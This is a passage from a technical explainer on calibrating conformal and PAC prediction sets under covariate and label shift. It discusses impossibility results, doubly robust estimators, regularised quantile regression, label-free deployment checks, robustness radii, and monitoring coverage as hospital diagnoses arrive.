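| | 20,000 | 4.8% | 7.8% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Subgroup at 2% of target, B = 21 | 2,000 | 21.6% | 38.7% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
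| | 5,000 | 15.1% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| | 20,000 | 6.6% | 7.6% | 7.8% | 14.7% |
| Subgroup at 1% of target, B = 51 | 2,000 | 14.0% | all labels | 12.5% | 12.3% |
| | 5,000 | 10.6% | 35.9% | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| | 20,000 | 7.1% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Normal mean shift, B = 33 | 2,000 | 38.3% | 75.4% | 28.1% | all labels |
| | 5,000 | 17.9% | 23.7% | 15.1% | all labels |
| | 20,000 | 7.7% | 9.8% | 7.3% | all labels |

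The method in the last column doesn't use the weights. It applies the Clopper–Pearson rule to the source scores and lowers the permitted miss rate from α to α minus the total variation distance between source and target. When the subgroup makes up 1% of the target, the distance is about one percentage point, so the permitted miss rate falls from 5% to 4%.

With 2,000 examples, this allowance and clipped rejection sampling gave the narrowest sets for the subgroup shifts. The two methods are nearly the same here because the selected cap was 1, at which rejection sampling keeps almost every example. Their lead over the clipped quantile was one to two percentage points, which could be chance at this sample size. For the normal shift, clipped rejection sampling led by ten points.

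With 5,000 examples, the clipped quantile gave the narrowest sets for the 2% subgroup, and clipped rejection sampling gave the narrowest for the normal shift. For the other two subgroups, the best methods were within about a point of each other. With 20,000 examples, the inflated quantile gave the narrowest sets for all three subgroups and was within half a point of the best method for the normal shift. With 20,000 examples and the stricter δ = 0.01, it gave the narrowest sets for all four shifts, though some differences were tiny.

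Ignoring the shift and adding an allowance for it gives narrower sets only while the calibration set is small and the distance is well below α. More data reduce the sampling margin but not the allowance, so this method's sets remained 14.7% wider for the 2% subgroup. By Pournaderi's approximate formula, the unclipped weighted quantile starts to give narrower sets at about 7,500, 4,300 and 20,200 calibration examples for the three subgroups, in the order of the table. For the normal shift, the distance is 38 percentage points, which exceeds the permitted 5%, so the method that ignores the shift returns every label at any sample size.

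Several other methods returned every label when data were scarce. Of the 24 combinations of shift, sample size and δ, unclipped rejection sampling did so in three, all with 2,000 examples, and the empirical Bernstein version of learn then test did so in 14. The unclipped quantile with Bentkus's inequality always gave a finite median width, but at δ = 0.01 and 2,000 examples it was 73% wider than the reference for the normal shift.

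A sharper method could still reduce these margins. Pournaderi looked for the smallest inflation that would have kept failures within δ in the simulated samples. That inflation added 2% to 17% to the width, and the best certificate added 1.7 to 3.5 times as much. Part of the gap arises because the certificates allow for the worst case of where the misses fall. Estimating where they actually fall could narrow the gap, but the estimate's error again depends on B.

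### When the chi-squared divergence is infinite

All these margins shrink roughly as 1/√m, where m is the size of the calibration set, so four times the data roughly halves them. Without clipping, this rate requires the finite chi-squared divergence mentioned earlier, a condition Pournaderi derived in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (November 2026).

The error in the weighted share of scores below a threshold t comes from an average of the terms w(X_i)(I_i − F_Q(t)), where I_i is 1 if example i scores at most t and 0 otherwise, and F_Q(t) is the true target share. When F_Q(t) = 0.9, the second factor is either 0.1 or −0.9, so the variance of each term is between 0.01K² and 0.81K². If K² is infinite, so is the variance, and the error multiplied by √m does not converge in distribution as m grows. For any shift in the mean of a normal input, K² = exp(d²), which is finite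 even though the weights have no upper limit.

A change in spread can violate the condition. If the source is standard normal and the target is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the weight grows like exp(x²(1 − 1/s²)/2). Its mean square is finite only if s² is below 2, so the divergence is infinite when the target's standard deviation is more than about 1.41 times the source's.

The rate then depends on how quickly large weights become rare. Suppose the probability of a weight above t falls roughly like t^(−p), with p between 1 and 2, and the scores are unrelated to the size of the weights among the most extreme inputs. Pournaderi proves that the coverage error then shrinks like m^(−(1 − 1/p)), apart from a slowly changing factor. In the normal example, p = s²/(s² − 1), so a target with twice the source's standard deviation (s = 2) has p = 4/3. The error then falls only like m^(−1/4),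 and halving it takes about 16 times as much calibration data.

The errors also stop following a normal distribution, so inflation based on a normal approximation is too small. Their limit is a "stable" distribution, in which single extreme examples still matter however large the sample is. If the sets cover nearly all of the most extreme inputs, the largest errors reduce coverage, because a huge weight on a low score pulls the threshold down. If the sets miss those inputs, the largest errors make the sets too wide.

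Wang and Goel's ratio 1/(2√x) also has an infinite divergence, but its p is exactly 2. The theorem about slower rates does not cover this ratio, but the usual rate is still lost. Clipping restores the usual rate but adds a bias that is fixed for a given cap b and falls roughly like b^(−(p − 1)) as b rises. For p = 2, raising the cap tenfold reduces the bias tenfold. For p = 4/3, the same reduction requires a cap about a thousand times as high.

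## What can be guaranteed when nothing is assumed about the weights?

Every finite-sample guarantee so far has relied on some knowledge of the density ratio. Qiu and colleagues prove that without such knowledge, only sets that tell the user almost nothing can have a finite-sample PAC guarantee. Suppose that inputs and labels are continuous, and that a procedure meets the PAC requirement on the target for every pair of populations related by covariate shift. Then for every such pair and almost every label value y,

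P(the set for a new target input contains y) ≥ 1 − α − δ,

where the probability covers the data, the new input and any random choices the procedure makes.

With α = δ = 0.05, prediction sets for house prices would have to include prices of about one cent and about a trillion dollars, each at least 90% of the time, however informative the data are. A similar result holds for discrete labels. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves the corresponding result for average coverage, with a lower bound of 1 − α. It also shows that the sets must have infinite expected length if labels can take any real value.

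### A shift that no sample reveals

An extreme example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the target inputs are uniform over trillions of tiny intervals spread across this range, with a total length of one billionth. The density ratio exists and equals one billion inside the intervals and zero elsewhere.

With 10,000 calibration examples, the chance that any of them falls inside an interval is 1 in 100,000. The unlabelled target inputs also look uniform, because the intervals are too fine to detect with a sample of realistic size. The analyst therefore sees no sign of a shift and has no labels from the inputs on which the model will run. Those labels can follow any distribution without violating covariate shift, as long as the labels of the rare source inputs inside the intervals follow the same distribution. A procedure that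 is valid for every covariate shift must allow for every such label distribution.

The proof by Qiu and colleagues covers every procedure by turning its prediction sets into a hypothesis test:

1. A PAC guarantee implies an average miss rate of at most α + δ, because the miss rate is at most α for most calibration samples and at most 1 for the remaining fraction δ.
2. Take one further example with its label, and test whether covariate shift holds. If the example comes from the target, reject the hypothesis when the set misses the label. If it comes from the source, reject at random with probability α + δ. When covariate shift holds, this test rejects with probability at most α + δ.
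3. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that, for continuous data, no such test can reject a false hypothesis more often than its permitted false-alarm rate. So even if the target labels followed a completely different distribution, the sets would miss them with probability at most α + δ.
4. The procedure never sees target labels, so its sets are the same whatever those labels are. If the target labels were all close to some value y, the sets would still have to cover them. They must therefore contain almost every y with probability at least 1 − α − δ.

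### How the finite-sample methods avoid the result

The methods in earlier sections have finite-sample guarantees because each assumes something that excludes hidden shifts or makes them harmless.

| Method | Assumption about the weights | Result for the tiny intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | The analyst knows them up to a constant factor | Every set contains all labels |
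| Unweighted PAC sets at miss rate α/B | None exceeds a known B | B is a billion, so the sets contain all labels |
| PAC sets with interval weights | They are nearly constant within each bin | Each bin mixes weights of zero and a billion, so the assumption fails |
| Clipped weighted conformal prediction | The ratio is in or near a chosen family of functions | No simple family contains this ratio, so the assumption fails |

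The proof also fails when the weights are known. It relies on the theorem of Shah and Peters, which requires that population, input and label can have almost any joint distribution, and known weights rule out most of these distributions.

Some of these assumptions are more credible than others. A survey's sampling plan can supply exact weights, and a study's design can supply a bound B. But the data alone cannot confirm that weights are nearly constant within bins, or that the family of ratios chosen by Wang and Goel contains the true one.

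### Modelling the misses as well as the weights

The alternative is a guarantee that holds only in the limit of large samples. Labelled source data also contain information about where the model fails, so an analyst does not have to rely only on the estimated weights converging quickly.

For a threshold t, let e_t(x) be the probability that the set misses the label of an input x. Under covariate shift, this function is the same in both populations. The analyst can therefore estimate it by training a classifier on source data to predict misses. Let I be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The target miss rate then has two expressions:

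E_Q[e_t(X)] = E_P[w(X) I].

The left side requires a model of the misses but no weights, while the right side requires weights but no model of the misses. Qiu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues combine the two in equivalent ways. With m labelled source examples and N_Q unlabelled target inputs X̃_j, the estimate of the target miss rate is

M̂(t) = (1/N_Q) Σ ê_t(X̃_j) + (1/m) Σ ŵ(X_i)(I_i − ê_t(X_i)).

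The first sum averages the predicted misses over the target. The second corrects this average using the miss model's errors on labelled source examples, weighted to resemble the target.

To find the bias, treat ê_t and ŵ as fixed. The first sum has expected value E_Q[ê_t(X)], which exceeds the truth by E_P[w(X)(ê_t(X) − e_t(X))]. The correction has expected value E_P[ŵ(X)(e_t(X) − ê_t(X))]. Adding the two gives

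bias = E_P[(ŵ(X) − w(X))(e_t(X) − ê_t(X))].

The bias is zero if either model is exactly right. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is never larger than the product of the two root-mean-square errors. If these errors are 0.5 for the weights and 0.05 for the misses, the bias is at most 2.5 percentage points. The general bound for weights alone would allow a loss of up to 25 points.

In the day-and-night example, the true weights are 5/9 for daytime images and 5 for night-time ones, and the wrong weights are 7/9 and 3. The threshold misses 4% of the daytime images and 24% of the night-time ones, so the true target miss rate is 14%.

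| Weights | Predicted misses, day and night | Miss model alone | Weights alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6%, 6% (wrong) | 6% | 14% | 14% |
| Wrong | 4%, 24% (right) | 14% | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | 5%, 19% (partly right) | 12% | 10% | 12.8% |
| Wrong | 6%, 6% (wrong) | 6% | 10% | 10% |

In the second row, for example, the miss model predicts 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 24% = 14%, and its errors average zero in each group, so the wrong weights add no error to the combined estimate. When the miss model is only partly right, the combined estimate is better than either model's own. When the miss model does not distinguish day from night, it does not reduce the error from wrong weights.

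The product form helps less if both models fail on the same inputs. This is a real risk because both learn from source data, and the true weights can be largest where that data is sparsest.

### Protection from a good quantile model

Researchers use the term "doubly robust" for several guarantees of different strength. In *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, Lei and Candès use it for weighted conformal prediction with a quantile-based score. A model estimates a lower and an upper quantile of the label at each input, for example the 5% and 95% points. The score measures how far the label lies outside the interval between them, and is negative if the label lies inside. The procedure then widens or narrows every interval by the weighted threshold.

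If the estimated quantiles are accurate, the intervals cover 90% of labels at every input. The 90th percentile of the scores is then close to zero at every input, so the weighted threshold is also close to zero and coverage stays near 90%, even if the weights are badly wrong. Average coverage is therefore approximately right if either the weights or the quantiles are accurate.

Lei and Candès report that their intervals reached the intended coverage in simulations and on real data and were reasonably short. Existing methods for individual treatment effects had coverage well below the intended level, even in simple models with at most ten variables.

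Yang and colleagues say this method's loss of coverage is on the order of the smaller of the two errors. If both errors are 0.1, the loss is on the order of 0.1, while the product of the errors is 0.01. They also say it is unclear whether the protection extends to other scores.

### Average coverage from the combined estimate

Yang and colleagues choose the lowest threshold at which M̂(t) is at most α. The method works with any score. Average coverage falls below 1 − α by at most a multiple of the product of the two errors plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the total sample size. This bound goes to zero as n grows if either model converges to the truth, even slowly. But it contains an unspecified constant, so an analyst cannot use it to certify a given set.

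In the version with the weakest assumptions, the analyst fits the score, the two models and the threshold on three separate parts of the data. Yang and colleagues compared this version and two others with weighted conformal prediction over 500 repetitions at 90% nominal coverage. The data were a simulation with 2,000 units and four variables, and the aircraft-noise recordings with an artificial shift.

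| Method | Simulation: coverage, width | Aircraft noise: coverage, width |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, three splits | 90%, 3.30 | 90%, 25.8 |
| Doubly robust, two splits | 90%, 3.29 | 88%, 25.2 |
| Doubly robust, all data reused | 90%, 3.29 | 94%, 27.9 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 97%, 7.41 | 99%, 47.7 |

The widths in the last row understate the problem because the researchers counted infinite intervals as having a width of 10 in the simulation and 50 on the recordings. Weighted conformal prediction gave infinite intervals more than half of the time in the simulation and more than 90% of the time on the recordings.

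Extreme estimated weights are a more likely cause of this than the shift itself. The shift probably did not cause it, because with the true weights and only 300 calibration examples, the rule for all-label sets would give infinite intervals to well under 1% of the simulated target. Tibshirani and colleagues had obtained 91.0% coverage on the same recordings with estimated weights. The doubly robust method also uses one threshold for all inputs, so a single large test weight cannot make an interval infinite. Including weighted conformal prediction with a single threshold would have made the comparison more informative.

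The doubly robust method can fall short of its target coverage in samples of this size. When Yang and colleagues chose the regression model's penalty by cross-validation, coverage on the recordings fell to 84%.

### A PAC guarantee in the limit

Qiu and colleagues aim for a PAC guarantee, so their method, PredSet-1Step, adds a margin to the estimated miss rate. For each threshold t on a fixed list, it computes the estimate M̂(t) and its standard error. It splits the data into parts and evaluates each part with models fitted on the others, so that neither of the two models is tested on its own training data. The upper confidence limit at δ = 0.05 is M̂(t) plus 1.645 standard errors. The method picks the lowest threshold for which this limit is below α at that threshold and every higher one.

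The probability of success approaches at least 1 − δ as the sample grows, but this guarantee is generally not doubly robust. If one model stays wrong, M̂(t) still converges to the true miss rate, but its errors no longer follow the normal distribution that the confidence limit depends on. Both models therefore have to converge, and the product of their errors has to shrink faster than 1/√n, which happens if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4).

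Qiu and colleagues describe two exceptions. First, an analyst who knows one of the two functions exactly can use it directly, even if the model for the other is wrong. One function is known, for example, when a study measures everyone's inputs and then randomly chooses whose labels to collect, using known probabilities. Second, if both models have a simple parametric form and at least one is correct, a bootstrap can supply the confidence limit.

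The proven rate of convergence is slow. The bound on the shortfall in confidence is proportional to n^(1/4) times the square root of the product of the two errors. If each error shrinks like n^(−1/3), the bound shrinks only like n^(−1/12), so ten times as much data reduces it by 17%. Qiu and colleagues expect that a sharper analysis could improve the bound.

In simulations, the method did better than this rate suggests. Qiu and colleagues drew 200 datasets at each of four sizes from 500 to 4,000, with α = δ = 0.05. In one setting, 2 of 20 input variables shifted. PredSet-1Step performed reasonably with 2,000 or more observations. Methods that used only the miss model or only the weights kept the miss rate within its limit in fewer than 90% of datasets, even with 4,000 observations. PAC sets that ignored the shift got worse as the sample grew. With up to 2,000 observations, an extension of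 rejection sampling to estimated weights did much worse than the other methods. Without shift, PredSet-1Step was about as good as the ordinary PAC procedure with 2,000 or more observations.

The researchers also applied the method to a South African study that recorded which participants became infected with HIV. Urban and rural communities were the source, and communities on the edges of towns were the target. The researchers hid the target outcomes during calibration, then used them to measure coverage. The goal was at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

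| Target | PredSet-1Step | Ignoring the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1,418 people in communities with little HIV treatment | 96.0% (94.8% to 96.9%) | 91.9% (90.4% to 93.2%) |
| All 5,136 people | 94.1% (93.4% to 94.7%) | 93.0% (92.3% to 93.6%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for coverage. Qiu and colleagues deliberately created the more severe shift in the smaller group, and the correction restored coverage there. In the full target, coverage stayed below 95% even after the correction. They suggest that the covariate shift assumption may not hold exactly in these data, in which case accurate weights and an accurate miss model would not be enough. Each row comes from a single calibration sample, so the study cannot test the 95% confidence level.

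### Regularised quantile regression

In *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) avoid fitting a separate model of the weights. Their threshold is a function h(x) of the input, such as a linear function of a neural network's last hidden layer. The prediction set contains every label with a score of at most h(x).

The method builds on the pinball loss, which charges (1 − α)(s − h) when the score s is above the threshold and α(h − s) when it is below. Among constant thresholds, the 1 − α quantile of the scores minimises the average loss. If h can vary, the loss at the minimum must not change when we move h slightly in any permitted direction g(x), which requires

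E_P[g(X)(C − (1 − α))] = 0,

where C is 1 if the set contains the label and 0 otherwise. If the true ratio w is a permitted direction, setting g = w turns this into the statement that target coverage is exactly 1 − α.

The true ratio is more likely to be a permitted direction if the family of functions is large, but a large family also makes overfitting more likely. Joshi and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls a multiple of h towards w. As in least-squares importance fitting, expanding the squared distance removes the unknown ratio from every term that matters. The method minimises

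E_P[pinball loss of h] + λ(β² E_P[h(X)²] − 2β E_Q[h(X)])

over h and the number β, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the pinball loss needs labels. The penalty needs just the source average of h² and the target average of h, which are much easier to estimate than a function of thousands of variables.

With unlimited data and a linear family that contains w, target coverage is at least 1 − α. The penalty adds 2λβ E_P[(βh(X) − w(X))²] to coverage, so a strong penalty can make the sets larger than necessary. If the family does not contain w, coverage can fall by up to the root-mean-square distance between w and the closest function in the family. The method therefore still depends on a model of the ratio, although it never estimates the whole ratio. Finite samples add error terms with unspecified constants, one of which shrinks only like m^(−1/4) for a fixed λ.

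The theory suggests a larger λ when unlabelled inputs are plentiful. Joshi and colleagues try ten values up to the suggested order of magnitude. They choose the value that gives the smallest gradient of the objective on held-out data, because a small gradient implies a small coverage error. They need no target labels to make this choice.

They tested the method on RxRx1, which contains microscope images of cells that had received one of 1,339 genetic treatments. The images come from 51 laboratory experiments, whose conditions differ. A network trained on 37 of the experiments predicted the treatment. Each of the other 14 experiments served once as the target, with the remaining 13 as the source. The table shows the average absolute difference between coverage and the nominal 90%.

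| Method | Average deviation from 90% |
|---|---|
| Regularised quantile regression | 1.6 points |
| Doubly robust method of Yang and colleagues | 2.6 points |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 4.0 points |
| Protection against the worst shift of a given size | 5.3 points |
| No correction | 5.4 points |

The sets were about as large as those of the other methods. The result supports modelling the scores as well as the weights, and avoiding a full estimate of the ratio for images. But the measure treats excess and missing coverage alike, so it does not show how often a method fell below 90%.

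On data about violent crime in American communities, with 127 input variables, uncorrected sets covered too little for two of the four shifts and too much for the other two. Regularised quantile regression again had coverage closest to the nominal level overall. But in Wang and Goel's later comparison on wildlife photographs, a method of this kind was no better on average than weighted conformal prediction.

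### When the ordinary weighted threshold wastes data

The doubly robust estimators come from semiparametric efficiency theory, which determines the lowest large-sample variance that an estimator can have without a parametric model of the data. In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi applies this theory to known weights and shows that the corrected threshold described earlier, which uses the known average weight of one, reaches this minimum. For the ordinary weighted threshold, m times the variance of the miss rate exceeds the minimum by

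Cov_Q(w(X), C)² / Var_P(w(X)).

The ordinary threshold is therefore efficient if and only if weight and coverage are uncorrelated in the target population. Otherwise, the calibration sample's average weight provides information about the error in the estimated coverage.

Suppose the threshold misses 1% of the daytime images and 19% of the night-time ones. Then m times the variance is 0.41, and the excess is 0.0225, or about 5%. The correction would save the analyst only about one calibration example in twenty, far less than in the rare-subgroup case when the misses fall on the largest weights.

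## What can be checked without labels once the model is in use?

Suppose a hospital adopts a model that reads chest X-rays. The supplier calibrated it on labelled images from a second hospital, weighted them to resemble the first hospital's images, and promises that the prediction sets contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. The first hospital has plenty of images but no confirmed diagnoses yet, so its staff can check the weights and the size of the sets, but not whether the sets reach 90% coverage.

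### Checks on the weights and the sets

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight of held-out source inputs, which should be near one | Wrongly scaled weights, or target inputs that the source lacks | Wrong weights that also average one |
| Weighted source inputs against new target inputs | Differences in the input mix that the weights failed to remove | Differences in features that nobody compares |
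| Largest share of the total weight held by one example | A threshold that depends on very few examples | Regions without any calibration examples |
| Fraction of inputs that get every label | Sets too large to be useful | Low coverage among the other sets |
| Rehearsal on resampled source data | Unstable weight estimates, large sets, programming errors | Errors in the original weights, or a changed relation between inputs and labels |

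In the day-and-night example, the wrong weights of 7/9 and 3 average exactly one over the source, so checking their average doesn't reveal the error. Comparing the weighted source inputs with the target inputs does reveal it, because the weighted source has too few night-time images. An analyst who doesn't know which features to compare can train a second classifier to tell weighted source inputs from new target inputs. If it beats chance on held-out data, the weighted source still differs from the target, though the difference may not affect the scores.

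Exact weights can also average less than one. When the mean of a normal input shifts by three standard deviations, the average over a typical sample of 10,000 source inputs is about 0.9, because the sample lacks the rare inputs with the largest weights.

A rehearsal tests the whole procedure on a mock target:

1. Split the labelled source examples that played no part in training into two halves.
2. Draw examples from one half with replacement, with probability proportional to the estimated weights, and hide their labels.
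3. Run the full procedure with the other half as the calibration set, and estimate the weights again.
4. Uncover the hidden labels and measure coverage and set size.
5. Repeat with new splits.

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) used artificial shifts in this way to test ordinary conformal prediction on nine regression datasets. The test inputs were tilted along the direction in which they varied most. Even with small tilts, unweighted 95% intervals frequently contained fewer than 95% of the true outcomes.

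The mock target is built from the estimated weights, so those weights are correct for it by construction, and the rehearsal cannot show whether they are correct for the real target. It also cannot show whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed in the real target, because that relation is the same in both halves. If a few inputs have most of the weight, the mock target consists largely of copies of them.

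### Two worlds with the same data

No check on these data can establish coverage, however elaborate it is. Suppose that every patient at the new hospital has a certain kind of X-ray, for which the prediction set is "pneumonia or heart failure". At the old hospital, 90% of patients with such an image had one of these two conditions and 10% had tuberculosis. Now consider two possible worlds:

| | Tuberculosis among these patients, old hospital | Tuberculosis among these patients, new hospital | Coverage at the new hospital |
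|---|---|---|---|
| Relation unchanged | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Tuberculosis more common | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The old images, old diagnoses and new images have the same distribution in both worlds, so any statistic computed from them does too. An alarm that went off 95% of the time in the world with 50% coverage would go off just as often in the world with 90% coverage.

The prediction sets are also the same in both worlds. A method that guarantees 90% coverage in the second world must also add tuberculosis to most of the sets in the first, where it isn't needed. Whether that precaution is worthwhile depends on information from outside the data, such as local tuberculosis rates.

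### Sets that allow the label relation to change

An analyst can choose how much distribution shift the prediction sets should withstand and raise the coverage level accordingly. Cauchois and colleagues guarantee coverage for every target distribution within a chosen divergence of the source, whether the inputs, the labels or both have changed.

Let β be the coverage on the source and D the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions of inputs with their labels. The most efficient way to lower coverage is to make all missed examples more common by the same factor. Coverage on the target is therefore at least

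β − √(Dβ(1 − β)).

For D = 0.02, the analyst needs a level of 93.5% to guarantee 90% coverage. For the day-and-night shift, D is 1.8 and the required level is 99.5%. The required level is this high because the method has to protect against every shift of that size, even though the analyst can tell from the unlabelled inputs which shift in the inputs has occurred.

Ai and Ren (2025), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, weight the calibration scores to correct for the change in the inputs and add a margin only for the change in the relation between inputs and labels. They usually measure the latter change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the target distribution, of the logarithm of the factor by which a label's probability given the input has changed. The procedure is weighted conformal prediction at a higher nominal coverage level. Errors in the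 estimated weights still reduce coverage.

Ai and Ren's simulation had 50 input variables, and the means of two of them shifted by up to 0.8 standard deviations. Large errors were also 1.59 times as likely in the target, which gives a KL divergence of 0.01. With a perfect model and exact weights, ordinary weighting at a 90% level would cover about 86% of the labels, and raising the level to 93.7% would restore 90% coverage. In 100 runs with estimated weights, their method had almost exactly the intended coverage when they gave it the true divergence, while weighting alone covered less than intended.

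The method of Cauchois and colleagues often returned infinite intervals in this simulation because its radius also had to include the shift in the inputs. At the largest shift, the combined divergence was 0.65, which required a level above 99.99%, higher than 1,000 calibration examples can support.

Ai and Ren found a similar pattern when they trained an income classifier on New York census data and applied it to South Dakota. Weighting improved coverage but left it below the 80% target. Adding the extra margin brought coverage close to the target for a wide range of radii.

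A third approach limits how much the probability of any label can change. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, developed it for medical and social data in which an unrecorded variable influences who receives a treatment. If this variable changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ, then the probability of each outcome, given the recorded inputs, differs between treated and untreated people by at most the same factor. For a deployed model, the same condition means that the probability of each label at a given input can rise or fall by at most a factor of Γ. The true weight then depends on the label as well as the input, and lies between w(x)/Γ and Γw(x).

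The miss rate can rise by at most a factor of Γ, so with large samples the analyst can permit a rate of α/Γ. The PAC version by Jin and colleagues uses this bound. Their version for average coverage is more cautious because it chooses worst-case weights the same way as the interval method of Park and colleagues, so it requires 97.3% coverage instead of 95% when Γ = 2.

The table gives the level needed for 90% coverage in the worst case, with exact input weights and large samples.

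| Permitted change in the labels at each input | Required level |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 0.01 | 93.7% |
| KL divergence of 0.51 | 99.98% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 93.3% |
| Factor of 2 | 95% |
| Factor of 5 | 98% |

The rise in tuberculosis from 10% to 50% has a KL divergence of 0.51 and changes probabilities by a factor of at most 5. Both corresponding rows would therefore protect against this shift, but the factor limit needs a much lower level because it rules out extreme changes in rare labels.

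### Who chooses the radius?

The guarantee holds only if the real change is no larger than the chosen limit (the radius), and the two-worlds argument shows that users cannot confirm this from unlabelled data. Ai and Ren suggest that users set the radius from knowledge of the application, estimate an upper limit on the change from a few labelled target examples, or compare the prediction sets for a range of radii.

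Cauchois and colleagues instead estimate the radius from labelled source data. They look for large regions of the input space where the model does badly and choose a radius that gives enough coverage there. They call the approach heuristic because the future shift may not resemble the variation within the source.

Estimating the radius from the original data did help on new versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, whose creators had carefully followed the original procedures. Ordinary conformal sets covered 80% of the labels instead of 90% on the new ImageNet images, and 88% instead of 95% on the new CIFAR-10 images. All three ways of estimating the radius raised coverage, and the sets were not much larger.

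Jin and colleagues report, for each person, the smallest Γ at which the evidence for a positive treatment effect disappears, so they don't have to choose a single limit. In data on a programme that encouraged students to believe that ability can grow, this value was above 2 for 7.2% of the students. A hospital could similarly report how large Γ must be before a dangerous diagnosis enters a patient's prediction set.

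### When disease prevalence changes

Label shift, in which only the class frequencies change, is often a more realistic assumption in medicine than covariate shift, because diseases cause the symptoms and images used to diagnose them. In an epidemic, for example, more people have the disease, but it may look the same on a scan.

Suppose that 10% of patients at the old hospital and 30% at the new one have a disease. At both hospitals, a scan is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The share of positive scans rises from 18% to 34%. The probability that a patient with a positive scan is ill rises from 50% to 79%, so the covariate shift assumption does not hold.

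Under covariate shift, the analyst would weight positive scans by 1.9 and negative ones by 0.8, and would estimate that only 18% of the new patients are ill. Under label shift, the analyst can recover the true prevalence q from the unlabelled scans by solving 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.34, which gives q = 0.3. The weights are then 3 for ill patients and 7/9 for healthy ones. Both assumptions fit the 34% rate of positive scans, so the analyst cannot tell from the scans alone which one is right.

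Si, Park and colleagues (2024), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, extend this calculation to many classes and allow for sampling error. They put Clopper–Pearson intervals around the classifier's rates of correct and incorrect predictions on the source, and around the frequency of each prediction on the target. They carry these intervals through the steps of solving the equations to get an interval for each class weight, then apply the rejection-sampling procedure for interval weights. Unlike the ten bins for covariate shift, the class intervals need no smoothness condition, but the classifier has to be accurate enough for the equations to have a unique, stable solution.

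Si and colleagues tested the method with artificial label shifts, repeating each setting 100 times. On heart-disease survey data, the smaller of the two classes rose from 6% to 36.4% of examples, with 42,000 labelled source examples and as many unlabelled target examples. The method kept the miss rate below 10%, while PAC sets built without accounting for the shift, or for the uncertainty in the weights, violated their guarantee. On chest X-rays with six findings, one finding rose from 4.5% to 44.5% of cases. The method again kept the miss rate within its limit, but that limit was 30%, which would be too high for many clinical uses.

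The method is least useful for small shifts. When the share of one of ten image classes rose from 10% to 11.8%, the method's prediction sets were about as large as those of a crude worst-case method.

Hospitals sometimes know the local prevalence. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends weighting or resampling the calibration set to match it, for instance using patient records from past years. The study found that coverage failed under domain shift and when the mix of classes changed. It also suggests collecting new calibration data at each site.

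Other applied work assumes covariate shift. *COMPASS* (2025) uses weighted calibration for intervals around measurements from segmented medical images, because differences in how hospitals collect and process images can lower coverage. In chemistry, *Conformal Drug Property Prediction with Density Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2023) weights calibration molecules by an estimated density ratio. In an example that permits a 30% miss rate, weighting raises the threshold from 0.64 to 0.71. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) assumes label shift instead for data on how well compounds dissolve in water. It compares three ways of estimating the target's label distribution, and maximum likelihood restored coverage best.

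### What a few local labels buy

A small number of confirmed diagnoses can put an upper limit on the miss rate, which even thousands of unlabelled images cannot do. If the true miss rate were 5% or more, the chance of seeing no miss in 59 randomly chosen cases would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 such cases without a miss show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. This holds whatever has changed and requires no weights.

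Good prediction sets can easily fail such a short test. The table shows how many misses larger samples allow and how often sets with a true miss rate of 2% would pass.

| Labelled cases | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% |

The hospital has to fix the sample size and the prediction sets in advance. If it checks after every case and stops at the first favourable result, the 95% confidence no longer applies. The cases also have to be a random sample of the patients the hospital will use the model on. Patients with biopsy results, for example, may be unusually difficult to diagnose.

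The hospital could also use the 59 cases for calibration. If it sets the threshold at their highest score, then by the same calculation the new sets have a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. The sets may be large, but their guarantee doesn't depend on the old hospital's data, as long as the model was fixed beforehand.

Comparing the full distribution of local scores with the weighted source scores needs more labels. Pournaderi notes that passing this comparison would not prove that the weights are right or that covariate shift holds. A change in the labels can leave the distribution of scores unchanged, for instance when the errors change but the distribution of their absolute sizes does not. Coverage is then unaffected for the population tested, but it may change if the mix of patients changes again.

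### Monitoring as diagnoses arrive

A one-time audit covers only the patients seen during the audit period. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tests the assumptions continuously as labels arrive.

When a patient's diagnosis becomes known, the method computes a p-value, which is roughly the weighted share of scores at least as high as that patient's. If the weights are right and the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. As in the betting test of Almeida and colleagues, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against these assumptions. A bet on low p-values multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.02 raises it by 48% and a p-value of 0.9 lowers it by 40%. The hospital can check the total after every case and raise an alarm at 100 units. While the assumptions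 hold, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 1%. Since each bet can multiply the money by at most 1.5, an alarm takes at least 12 labelled cases.

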